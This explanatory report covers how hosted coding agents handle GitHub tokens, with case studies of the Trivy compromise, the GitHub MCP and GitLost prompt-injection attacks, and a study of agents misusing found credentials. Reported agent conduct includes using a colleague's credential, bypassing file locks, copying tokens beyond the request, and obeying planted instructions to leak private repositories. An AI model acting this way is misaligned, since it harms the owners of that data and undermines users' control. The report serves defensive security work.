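Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) similarly recommends that automated releases use fine-grained tokens, or installation tokens for specific repositories, instead of personal tokens that cover a whole organisation.

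### Applying the controls to the 135 repositories

The developer's user access token gives read access to 135 repositories and push access to 65, including 15 personal ones. Suppose again that the employer selects ten repositories for the app, and the developer can read eight of them and push to five. The developer then selects two personal repositories.

The table adds one control at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place.

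| Control added | Who applies it | Can read | Can push to | Can edit workflows in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 135 | 65 | 65 |
| Ten work repositories selected | Organisation owner | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Two personal repositories selected | Developer | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| No permission to edit workflows | Vendor | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Token for the task's repository only | Vendor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read-only access | Vendor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

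The employer's choice has the largest effect because the token then covers 112 fewer repositories. It also narrows the employer's installation token, which the developer's choice of personal repositories does not affect.

The controls also limit how far theft can spread through traps. If a thief steals the original token in a repository where the developer can push, they can set traps in up to 64 others. Limiting the token to selected repositories reduces that number to six, and limiting it to a single repository reduces it to zero.

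### What permissions cannot express

GitHub's permissions are too coarse to confine an agent to its own branch. GitHub puts commits, branches, releases and merges under one permission called "contents", which can be set to read or write. An app can't request a token that pushes only to branches whose names begin with "codex", or one that pushes commits but can't publish releases. A token with permission to save a small fix on a new branch also has permission to change the main branch.

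Repository administrators have to limit pushes with branch rules, such as a required review, which keeps direct pushes off the main branch. They can also block force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. These rules stop a thief from quietly changing the code that everyone else uses, provided the reviewer reads the change properly.

Rules that protect the main branch don't stop a thief from copying code or pushing a new branch whose workflow collects secrets. They also don't cover version tags, which are labels for particular commits. Many projects use a tag to select the version of a tool that they run, and an administrator needs separate rules to stop a thief from moving that tag to a different commit.

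Administrators often exempt an automation account from the rules so that it can publish releases without waiting for a person. Anyone who steals that account's token gets the exemption too.

### The compromise of Trivy

The attacks on Trivy, a security scanner maintained by Aqua Security, show how much damage an attacker can do with a broad token. The token belonged to an automation account, not a coding agent, but a company could give either one too much access.

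Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers used a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup in late February 2026 to extract a "privileged access token". The misconfigured workflow ran with the project's secrets whenever an outsider opened a pull request. According to Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, one step of the job took its instructions from files in the pull request, so the attacker could replace them. A comment in the workflow file wrongly said that the outsider's code never ran.

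The job had access to ORG_REPO_TOKEN, a personal access token belonging to the automation account aqua-bot. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) reports that at least 33 workflows used this token. BoostSecurity infers from the token's name and the attacker's actions that it covered the whole organisation. Aqua Security does not describe what the token could access, and Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (2026) notes that nobody had published its exact permissions.

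The attacker's actions support BoostSecurity's inference. Robert relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's audit logs. Unauthorised activity with the token began at 12:01 UTC on 27 February. Thirty-five minutes later, the attacker created a malicious security advisory in the separate repository for Trivy's code editor extension.

The attacker then published malicious versions of the extension. These versions started coding agents, including Codex and Claude, on developers' computers with approval requests turned off, and prompted them to collect credentials. On 1 March the attacker deleted years of Trivy releases, renamed the main repository and put an empty one in its place.

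Aqua Security replaced its credentials but missed some, and the attacker returned on 19 March. According to Aqua Security, the attacker used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags in trivy-action, which other projects use to run Trivy in their workflows, and all seven tags in a related repository. Projects that selected a version by its tag then ran code that stole their secrets. BoostSecurity reports that more than 10,000 workflows referred to trivy-action.

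Hirschberg (2026) reports in *When Your Friend's House Burns Down Twice* that the attackers spread the theft further by using stolen npm tokens to infect 47 packages with a worm.

The February theft led to the second attack, but it is unclear whether the attacker used the original token in March. BoostSecurity suspected that Aqua Security had never replaced it, while Aqua Security's account does not rule out that the attacker had kept or obtained another credential.

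If the job had contained no other useful secrets, a workflow token would have limited the attacker's access after the first theft to Trivy's main repository, protecting the extension and trivy-action. With write access to that repository, the attacker could still have deleted Trivy's releases or published a malicious one, so protecting Trivy itself also required narrower permissions. The workflow compared versions of a programming interface, so it probably needed little more than permission to read code and comment on pull requests.

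Branch protection rules were not a substitute for limiting the token's access. Cohen reports that the attacker pushed two commits directly to Trivy's protected main branch, which suggests that aqua-bot was exempt from the rules or had permission to bypass them. In March the attacker changed tags, which branch rules don't cover.

The attacker replaced every trivy-action tag except 0.35.0. Wiz (2026) credits GitHub's immutable releases feature, which prevents changes to a release and its tag after publication. Aqua Security gives the same explanation in one place, but elsewhere says the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attacker based the malicious versions, so there was little reason to replace it. The tag's survival is therefore weak evidence that immutable releases would have stopped the attack.

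Three days later, attackers made public 44 internal repositories that Aqua Security kept in a separate GitHub organisation for private work (OpenSourceMalware, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers changed them all within two minutes, using an automation account with administrator access to both organisations. Keeping private code in a separate organisation gave little protection when one token covered both.

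Aqua Security has since tightened permissions and reduced its use of long-lasting credentials. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised on behalf of the project and announced a full reset of credentials and stricter access control.

### What OpenAI changed after the Codex flaw

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's fixes limited the scope and lifetime of Codex's GitHub tokens during tasks. The narrower scope addressed a weakness, since SC Media describes the tokens as short-lived but with high permissions by default.

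Neither account defines "scope". OpenAI may have limited each token to the task's repository, removed some permissions, or done both. It also hasn't said whether the change applied to user access tokens, installation access tokens, or both. These details matter because a token without permission to edit workflows could still cover all 135 repositories, and a token limited to one repository could still expose that repository's secrets.

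OpenAI's guide for administrators does not list the permissions a Codex token has in each task. A company can check the app's permissions on GitHub, but that list shows only the most a token could have. Until OpenAI publishes more, a cautious company should assume that a token may cover everything the installation allows.

### The costs of narrower tokens

Narrow tokens cause the most trouble when a task needs several repositories. A project may depend on a private library in another repository, and its tests will fail if the agent can't fetch the library. GitHub allows up to 500 repositories per request, so the vendor can include the library if somebody lists it in advance. Tasks are harder to handle when the agent finds out halfway through that it needs another repository.

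An installation token also can't cover repositories that belong to different owners. Mistral requires all the repositories in a project to belong to the same user or organisation, so users need a separate project for each owner. This is inconvenient for a developer who wants to use a single task to change both an open-source library and the company software that uses it.

Another drawback of installation tokens is that work done with them appears under the app's name, so colleagues may have to look elsewhere to find out who requested a change. Mistral uses the developer's user access token for code changes, which keeps the developer's name on the pull request.

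GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if the agent opens one under the developer's name, somebody else has to approve it. If the agent opens it under the app's name, the developer who requested the work may be able to approve it without a second person checking the code. A user access token limited to one repository avoids this problem, although a thief can still use it to impersonate the developer in that repository.

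Selecting repositories by hand also makes more work for administrators, who have to add new projects, answer requests for access and remove repositories that the agent no longer needs. Four of the seven common problems in Mistral's guide involve a repository that the agent can't reach. An administrator who gets such complaints every week may be tempted to choose "all repositories" instead.

Software can do some of the checking. Hirschberg recommends OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that looks for missing branch protection, excessive workflow token permissions and dangerous workflows like Trivy's. But somebody still has to act on the results. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged the weakness in Trivy's workflows in November 2025, three months before the attack.

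## Keeping the token out of the agent's container

A narrow token limits the damage from a theft, but the thief still gets a working credential. The maker of a coding agent can also try to leave no credentials in the container. One way is to delete them before the model starts work. Another is to use a credential proxy, a service outside the container that adds the real token to approved requests, so the token never enters the container.

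Deleting a token protects it if the model later follows an attacker's instructions. A proxy also protects it from hostile commands that run before the deletion, as in the branch-name attack. But an agent can still publish private code it has permission to read, as researchers showed in 2025 and 2026.

### Deleting secrets before the model starts

Codex deletes the secrets that users store for setup scripts, such as a package server's password, before the agent phase begins, according to OpenAI.

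This is simple, and ordinary tools work unchanged because an installer finds the password in the usual place. It suits a credential needed only at the start of a task. If the agent needs a credential later, for example to push its changes, Codex has to supply one again or do the work from outside the container.

Deletion also works only if everything that runs during setup is trustworthy, and setup often runs third-party code, such as packages' install scripts. A malicious package could read the secrets and send them out over the internet connection that setup needs, even if Codex itself had no flaw.

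### One push through Claude Code's proxy

In the cloud version of Claude Code, each session runs in a virtual machine, which isolates it much as a container does. According to Anthropic, the user's GitHub token stays encrypted on the company's servers. Git gets only a limited credential, which it sends to a proxy instead of to GitHub.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains what the proxy does with a push. Suppose Claude has repaired a login page on a branch called "fix-login" and runs the "git push" command:

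1. Git sends the new commits to the proxy with the limited credential.
2. The proxy checks that the credential is valid.
3. The proxy reads the request to see where the commits are going. If the target is not the session's own branch, it refuses.
4. The proxy attaches the user's real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub checks the token as usual and accepts the commits.

The check in step 3 confines the agent to its own branch, which GitHub's permissions cannot do.

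The proxy also restricts requests to GitHub's API to the repositories attached to the session, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. A script that reads the environment variable where a GitHub token is usually stored gets the text "proxy-injected" instead. GitHub's command-line program still works because the proxy adds the real token after the request leaves the virtual machine.

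Users can undo this protection by storing their own GitHub token in the environment's settings. The token then enters the virtual machine unchanged, and every command there can read it, as can everyone else who uses the environment. Companies that run sessions on their own machines have to supply and protect the Git credentials themselves.

Anthropic used to have no comparable protection for other services' keys and advised users not to add any. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes "network secrets", which sessions can use but not read.

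### OpenAI's broker and NVIDIA's request rules

OpenAI now recommends a similar design to developers who build their own agents on its service. Its *Sandbox security* advises keeping other companies' credentials outside the agent's environment and sending requests through a credential broker (another name for a credential proxy). It warns that copying a secret from a secure store into the environment still exposes it to code the agent writes.

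One key has to stay inside the container, where the agent's code can read it, but it only lets the environment connect to OpenAI. The developer's more powerful key stays outside. This is advice to customers, so it does not show that OpenAI uses a broker for GitHub tokens in Codex cloud.

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs coding agents in a sandbox and checks the requests they send. Its rules can specify which program may send which kind of request to which repository, whereas many network filters can only allow or block a whole site. By default, an agent can read from GitHub but not write to it.

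In an example from NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a user asks Claude Code to write a short program and push it. OpenShell's proxy blocks the push before it reaches GitHub and records the reason. The user then adds rules that let Git look up the branches of one repository, download its contents and push to it. Further rules block changes to branch protection through GitHub's GraphQL API, but they allow every kind of request about that repository through the REST API, including those changes.

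These rules are less precise than Anthropic's branch check. The push rule specifies the repository but not the branch, so it also allows a push to main.

The tutorial also leaves the token exposed. The user creates a classic personal access token, which OpenShell places in the sandbox as an environment variable. The rules limit what anyone can do with the token from inside the sandbox, but they would not apply to a thief who copied it to another computer.

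### The branch-name attack against each design

The table shows which credentials a thief could read if each of these systems had the flaw that Codex had, which let commands hidden in a branch name run inside the container during preparation.

| Design | What the thief could read | Where it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets deleted before the agent phase (Codex before the fixes) | The GitHub token and any setup secrets | Anywhere, until they expire or someone revokes them |
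| Claude Code's proxy | The limited credential | At Anthropic's proxy |
| OpenAI's recommended broker | The key that connects the environment | At OpenAI, only for connecting environments |
| NVIDIA's tutorial | The classic personal access token | Anywhere, until it expires or someone revokes it |

In all four cases, the commands could also read the code in the container and any other credential the user had put there.

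The developer in the earlier example had a user access token that covered 135 repositories. If that token stayed behind Claude Code's proxy and the session had one repository attached, the commands could reach only that one private repository. The thief would also have to act through the proxy, where Anthropic could see the requests and cut them off.

### What a thief can do without the real token

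While the session lasts, hostile commands can use the proxy as the agent does, to read the attached repositories, open pull requests and push to the session's branch. The proxy cannot distinguish a permitted push by the agent from one made by an attacker's commands.

A push can also start a workflow that collects Actions secrets and runs on a machine outside the container's network limits. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, by a developer who builds a sandbox for agents, calls GitHub Actions "a potent escape vector" for this reason. A branch check would not prevent this, because the hostile workflow can be on the permitted branch. The vendor therefore still has to withhold permission to edit workflows.

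The proxy itself is a valuable target. A hosted agent's vendor has to store users' GitHub tokens with or without a proxy, but a proxy also uses them while handling requests from machines that an attacker may control. For instance, it has to read the branch name in each push. If its programmers passed that name to a shell unsafely, they would recreate the Codex flaw in a place where an attacker might be able to get many users' tokens.

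GitHub uses a different arrangement for Agentic Workflows, its product for running agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub lists three privileged containers whose security the design depends on: a firewall, a proxy for requests to the model, and a gateway to the agent's tools. All three run on the same temporary machine as the agent. An attacker who took over one job's gateway would probably get that job's credentials but not those of every customer.

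### Limits on outbound connections

A thief also has to get stolen code or tokens out of the container. Codex blocks the most direct route by running its agent phase offline by default. An agent that needs to download packages or documentation can't work fully offline, so vendors also offer lists of permitted sites.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file access and network connections. If only connections are restricted, an agent may be able to escape the sandbox by changing a system file. An agent that can connect anywhere can send out whatever it can read.

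In Claude Code's cloud version, a user can turn off the session's network access, allow every site, write a list of allowed sites or keep the default list. The long default list includes GitHub, package registries and every address under Amazon's main cloud domain. Amazon assigns addresses under that domain to its customers' servers and storage, so an attacker can rent one. BeyondTrust's researchers collected the tokens they stole on an Amazon server, and the default list would have allowed a connection to that server if it used the server's Amazon address.

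Hostile commands could also include a token for the attacker's own GitHub account and use it to upload the victim's code to the attacker's repository. A filter that checks only the domain name couldn't distinguish this upload from an ordinary connection to GitHub. Claude Code's proxy guards against this by limiting API requests to attached repositories, and OpenShell can guard against it with rules for each repository.

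Such rules are easy to undermine by accident. In NVIDIA's sample policy, a separate group of rules for Python's package installers allows connections to GitHub without naming a repository. A malicious Python package might be able to use this group to get around the narrower rules.

Even a session with no network access must connect to its model, and Anthropic warns that data may leave the virtual machine through that connection.

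### The attack through GitHub's MCP server

In May 2025, the Swiss security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent could publish private information without anyone stealing its token. The agent used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. When the agent sends a request to read an issue or open a pull request, the server carries it out with the user's token.

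Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers filed an issue in the public repository with instructions for the agent to gather information about the author from the other repositories. Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

Claude followed the instructions in the issue. It read the private repositories and opened a public pull request containing the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The app normally asks users to approve each action, but Invariant Labs points out that many choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

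The agent had access to private data, read text from strangers and could send information out, a combination Willison calls a "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Removing any one of these would have stopped the attack. A token limited to the public repository, for example, would have left the agent with nothing private to publish.

Neither Invariant Labs' account nor DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* includes a reply from GitHub. Invariant Labs did not blame the server's code, and thought GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing it. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own commercial product could enforce.

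DevClass reports another proposal, to show agents only text from people who can already push to the repository. This would have hidden the attacker's issue from the agent, but it would also hide most bug reports filed by the public.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added secret scanning to its MCP server. The scan covers data going to and from public repositories. It can catch a password or token, but it would not flag somebody's salary or ordinary source code.

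### GitLost

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Noma obtained a private file from GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system designed to give agents "zero access to secrets". GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that a gateway holds the GitHub token and a separate proxy holds the key for the model. The agent can't write to GitHub directly, so it proposes a change, such as a comment, and other software checks the proposal before publishing it.

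*GitLost*, Levi's account of the attack of that name, describes a test workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the issue, which the researchers wrote to look like a note from a sales executive. It contained a remark about the colour of a login page, a question about a public README file, and a request for the same file from a private repository. The agent posted the private README in a public comment. The file held only a title and a few words, but the agent could have copied anything its token let it read.

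Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request when it stood alone but complied when the request began with "Additionally". Expert Insights identifies the agent as Copilot, but the workflow file that mcp.directory reproduces specifies Claude Opus 4.6.

GitHub's other checks did not stop the leak either. The workflow had permission to post a comment, and the agent posted one. According to mcp.directory, the rules limited the kinds of action the agent could take but did not check whether the comment contained text from a private repository.

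Noma used its own repositories, and several developers objected that the researchers had caused the problem. GitHub's default workflow token would not have covered the private repository, so Noma must have supplied a broader one, against GitHub's advice. mcp.directory accepts this but replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some companies have probably made the same mistake. GitLost is better described as a dangerous configuration than as a vulnerability in every Agentic Workflow, but keeping the token in a gateway did not make that configuration any safer.

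GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but at first said nothing in public. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. GitHub also had not added the warning about sharing keys between repositories that Noma proposed for its documentation.

### GitHub's later reply

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a later publication from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a filter much like the proposal of 2025. It keeps an agent from seeing text written by people the project does not trust. A project can set it to show an agent only merged code, for instance, or only text from the project's own members. An agent that sorts new bug reports still has to read what strangers write. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories.

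*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the product's full release to 28 October. About a week later, GitHub Next responded to GitLost. It agreed that the attacker had not needed to steal a token and presented an experimental feature called enclaves to prevent such leaks.

With enclaves, the main agent can read only the repository where it works. To learn something about a private repository, it sends a question and a list of possible answers to a program or a second agent in a separate sandbox. A broker rejects any answer not on the list, so the second agent can't send back a README even if it follows an attacker's instructions.

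The broker also limits how much information the answers can carry. It measures this in bits, where n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. A repository marked "confidential" has a limit of 8 bits for each run of the workflow.

In GitHub Next's example, the main agent asks whether a new version of some software is compatible (yes, no or unknown) and whether the project would have to migrate (yes or no). That makes six possible answers, which need three bits because two bits can distinguish only four. The broker counts four more bits because the second agent could signal something by how long it takes, and one for whether the request succeeded. The total is eight bits, which uses up the whole limit.

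The limit applies to each run separately, so an attacker who can start many runs can collect more. At 8 bits a run, extracting a 1,000-byte file would take up to about 1,000 runs, while a six-digit code, which is about 20 bits, would take only three. Enclaves therefore protect long files much better than short secrets, and a project that lets strangers start its workflow should also limit how often the workflow runs.

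Enclaves work only if the main agent has no other way to read the private repository. Other protections in Agentic Workflows also depend on the configuration. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections do not cover custom jobs, or write permissions that a project grants directly.

### Agents that use credentials they find

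An agent may misuse a credential even when there is no attacker. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested what three models did when an obstacle kept them from finishing a task. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had another model continue it, playing the user and inventing the results of commands.

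In one scenario, the user asked the agent to push its work and open a pull request. GitHub rejected the agent's own credential, but a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. In another, the agent needed to edit a file locked against changes. The table shows how often the models used the colleague's credential or bypassed the lock.

| Scenario | Runs with the behaviour, out of 100 for each model | Model with the most |
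|---|---|---|
| A colleague's credential in a nearby file | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| A locked file | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro considered that switching accounts "might be risky", then switched and opened the pull request as the colleague. When the simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could close the pull request, the agent used the colleague's account again to close it.

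The models may have treated the locked file as a fault to repair, since nobody had told them to leave it alone. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the scenario with a written rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs. Lim and Neo did not test a similar rule about colleagues' credentials.

The credential figures probably understate how often the models would misuse a credential they found, because in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential. The difference between one case and six is also too small to rank the models with confidence.

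There is also some evidence from real use. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running.

A credential proxy can keep the agent's own token out of the container, but it does not remove tokens that colleagues have saved in project files. Teams have to find and delete those themselves, and replace any that an agent could already have read.

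## Expiry, detection and revocation of stolen tokens

A token that a colleague saved in a project file may still work months later, while the token in a Codex container soon expires. A short lifetime gives a thief less time, but a script can copy hundreds of repositories in an hour. Before the token expires, the thief may also collect other passwords or plant a workflow, and these keep working afterward.

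### How long each token lasts

GitHub gives these lifetimes in its reference list of credentials:

| Credential | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| Workflow token | Until its job ends |
| Installation access token | 1 hour |
| User access token | 8 hours |
| Refresh token for a GitHub App | 6 months |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to 1 year, or no expiry if its creator chooses |
| Classic personal access token | No required expiry |

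The eight-hour limit is only a default. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, an app's owner can make its user access tokens last indefinitely, although GitHub advises against it.

An app exchanges its refresh token for a new user access token, so the user doesn't have to approve the app again every eight hours. At each exchange, GitHub issues a new refresh token and cancels both old tokens. A thief with a refresh token could keep access for months, but would normally need the app's secret too. The thief's first exchange would cut off the real app, which might alert the vendor.

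GitHub cancels a personal access token after a year without use, but a thief can prevent this by using the token. Organisations can set a maximum lifetime for the tokens they accept. According to GitHub, the default maximum is 366 days for fine-grained tokens, and there is none for classic tokens.

### Whether a short lifetime makes theft harmless

A short lifetime protects against delayed use of a stolen token. If an infostealer steals a user access token and someone buys it a week later, the token will usually have expired. A classic personal access token stolen from the same computer would probably still work.

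A short token life protects much less against a thief who has prepared a script. SecurityWeek reports that Phantom Labs got around the Codex token's short life by automating the attack. A trap such as a hostile branch name also supplies a new token whenever somebody starts a task on that branch, so the thief doesn't need any single token to last.

The one-hour limit on installation tokens does not stop a thief who has the app's private key, because the thief can use the key to request new tokens. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

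### How many repositories a script could copy

If the repositories average 100 MB each, including history, and the thief's server downloads at 25 MB per second, each repository takes four seconds to copy. The script can therefore copy 3,600 ÷ 4 = 900 repositories in an hour and 7,200 in eight hours. The table shows how these totals change with the average repository size. Its last two columns use the developer's user token and the employer's installation token from the earlier example.

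| Average size | Copied in 1 hour | Copied in 8 hours | Time to copy the user token's 135 | Time to copy the installation token's 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 9,000 | 72,000 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 100 MB | 900 | 7,200 | 9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 MB | 90 | 720 | 90 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The estimate assumes the script runs several clones at once, so the connection is never idle. CraftedSignal (2026) describes attackers who cloned thousands of repositories this way. The figures for small repositories are probably too high, because starting each clone also takes time.

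Expiry matters only in the last row, where an installation token would expire after the thief had copied 90 of the 300 repositories. Even then, the thief could copy only the latest version of each repository, which is often much smaller than the repository with its full history.

GitHub's rate limits would hardly slow the thief down. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, a user can normally make 5,000 API requests an hour, and some apps on company plans can make 15,000. Listing 300 repositories takes only a few requests. Git clones don't go through this API, but even if each counted as a request, 900 clones would be well below the limit.

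At four seconds each, the 3,800 or so repositories that attackers cloned from GitHub itself would take a little over four hours.

Planting workflows could be even faster than copying repositories. GitHub generally allows 80 content-creating requests a minute, up to 500 an hour. If the thief needs two requests for each repository, one to create a branch and one to add the file, planting workflows in all 65 repositories the developer's token can push to would take less than two minutes. If a vendor cut the token's lifetime to five minutes, the thief could therefore copy only about 75 repositories, but could still plant workflows in all 65.

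### What remains after the token expires

Revoking a stolen token does not recover code that attackers have already copied. In May 2026, attackers used a leaked token to download part of the source code of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and then tried to extort the company, according to ThaiCERT's *Grafana Discloses Security Breach After Attackers Used Leaked GitHub Token* (2026). Grafana found no evidence that they had reached customer data.

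Any passwords or keys in the copied code or in Actions secrets also keep working until their owners replace them. A planted workflow can collect more of them, because GitHub gives it a new workflow token each time it runs.

A thief may also add a deploy key, a long-lasting key that gives access to a single repository and doesn't belong to any user. An app needs the administration permission to add one. The Codex connector lacked that permission, but a thief who found a token with it among the stolen secrets could use that token instead.

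### What the audit log records

On GitHub, an organisation's audit log records who did what in its repositories and settings. Only the organisation's owners can open it. Each entry includes the action, the account responsible, the time and the country. For actions taken outside the website, it also shows how the user or app signed in, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*.

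An audit log entry for an action taken with a token includes the token's hash, a fingerprint that can't be turned back into the token. An owner who knows the hash can find every logged action taken with that token. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how to compute the hash from the token, but the victim of a theft from a hosted agent has probably never seen the token. The owner would have to find a suspicious entry, then search for the hash it contains.

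For signs of theft, GitHub recommends looking for:

- large numbers of clones or API requests, especially from an unfamiliar account or address
- pushes to branches with unusual names
- workflow runs at odd times, or changes to workflow files that nobody expected
- new deploy keys, apps or self-hosted runners.

Many of these records are available only on certain plans or if the company turned them on beforehand.

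| Record | Who can use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Most changes to settings, members and keys | Owners of any organisation | 180 days |
| Clones, fetches and pushes made with Git | Companies on GitHub Enterprise Cloud, through the API | 7 days |
| API requests | Companies that turned on recording and send their logs to their own storage | As long as the company keeps them |
| Network addresses | Companies that turned on their display | As long as the entry they belong to |

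A company that streams its audit log to its own storage can keep Git records for longer than seven days. GitHub leaves API requests out of this stream by default, so the company has to add them separately. Otherwise, a thief could download a repository through the API without leaving a trace of the download, because Git records don't include API downloads.

Seven days of clone records is too little to investigate a flaw that becomes public months later. BeyondTrust published the Codex flaw on 30 March 2026, 59 days after OpenAI's last listed repair. By then, a company without its own copy of the logs had lost every record of clones from before the repair. It could still look for new keys and changed settings as far back as the start of October 2025, because those records are kept for 180 days.

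Attackers can also delete some of the evidence. In wfx-loot, they removed most traces within about a minute, but Zorz reports that 92% of their test pull requests were still open when the campaign became public.

### Why a thief looks like the agent

GitHub identifies a request by its token, so the thief's actions appear in the log under the same account and app as the coding agent's. The log also records the user agent, a label that a program attaches to its requests, but the thief can use the same label as the coding agent.

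The thief's behaviour may not stand out either, because a coding agent also clones repositories, creates branches with machine-generated names and pushes code at night. The network address is the most useful difference, if the company records it, but it won't help if the hostile commands run inside the agent's container.

Token thieves are easier to detect when they are careless. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Datadog Security Labs tracked a campaign whose tools used labels such as "GitHub-Commit-Fetcher/1.3". Dozens of real users' accounts sent requests to the same organisation within a few minutes, and the campaign ran on servers from a hosting company with a history of abuse reports.

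A company could also compare GitHub's log with the agent's task history. A push to a repository where nobody had started a task would be suspicious even if the account, app and label looked normal.

### Cancelling the token

GitHub advises companies to treat a warning as real if they can't quickly rule it out, and to cut off access before investigating fully. They should save logs and copies of suspicious files before deleting anything.

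The user can revoke their authorisation of a coding agent's app, and the organisation's owner can suspend or uninstall the app. Either action alone leaves some access in place, so a company that doesn't know which kind of token the thief has should do both. The table shows how many of the example's repositories each stolen token would still cover.

| Action | User token | Employer's installation token |
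|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 300 |
| Developer revokes the app's authorisation | 0 | 300 |
| Employer suspends the app | 15 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Revoking the authorisation cancels the developer's user and refresh tokens for that app in every organisation. Suspending the app protects only the employer's repositories, so the thief can still use the user token on the developer's 15 personal ones.

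Anyone with a copy of a leaked token can ask GitHub to revoke it, even without a GitHub account. In March 2026, GitHub extended this service to user access tokens and refresh tokens (GitHub, 2026). The service does not accept installation tokens, which only the app can revoke individually.

Since August 2026, owners of companies that require employees to sign in through the company's own login system have also been able to withdraw one type of credential at a time, for one person or for everyone, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026). In the example, withdrawing the developer's user access tokens would have the same effect on the stolen token as suspending the app, leaving 15 repositories exposed, but it wouldn't affect the installation token.

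A company that controls its employees' GitHub accounts can delete their tokens and keys, but installation tokens, workflow tokens and some deploy keys will still work. GitHub warns that deleting everyone's credentials at once could take months to recover from, because so many automated jobs depend on them.

A workflow token can't be revoked manually, but an administrator can stop the running job, which makes the token expire, and turn off GitHub Actions so that no new job gets one.

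The user shouldn't reconnect the agent until the thief can no longer get in the same way. If a hostile branch is still in the repository and the flaw can still be exploited, the next task could expose a new token. If the thief got in through the user's ChatGPT account, the user has to secure that account first.

### Finding out what the token touched

Next, the company should export its Git records, since GitHub deletes them after seven days, and search the logs for the token's hash. The results may show which repositories the thief cloned or pushed code to.

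Logged activity in some repositories doesn't prove that the thief left the others alone. Unless the company has complete records of clones and API requests, it should assume that the thief copied everything the token could read. In the example, the company would have to check 135 repositories after the theft of a user token, even if the log showed activity in only three.

Companies that search their own files and logs for leaked tokens may also need to update their tools. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) began replacing its 40-character installation tokens with ones of about 520 characters, a change that also applies to workflow tokens. A scanner that looks for exactly 40 characters would miss the new tokens.

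### Replacing secrets and removing planted changes

The company then has to replace every secret the thief could have read and make sure the old ones no longer work. These include passwords in the code and its history, and the Actions secrets of any repository where the thief could have run or changed a workflow. SC Media reports BeyondTrust's advice to replace GitHub tokens regularly, but that adds little for tokens that expire within hours, and the secrets a thief collects with them are more likely to remain valid.

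If a planted workflow can still run, it may send the thief the new secrets too. The safest course is to turn off GitHub Actions in the affected repositories before replacing anything, and to turn it back on only after someone has checked every workflow on every branch.

GitHub's list of things to look for includes unfamiliar workflow files, deploy keys, self-hosted runners, newly authorised apps and webhooks, which automatically send information about a repository to an outside address. The affected company should also clear the Actions cache, in case the attacker planted a file there.

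The search has to extend beyond GitHub if any of the secrets gave access to a cloud account. Zorz advises checking each cloud account that the affected workflows could reach, because the wfx-loot script made changes in AWS and Azure.
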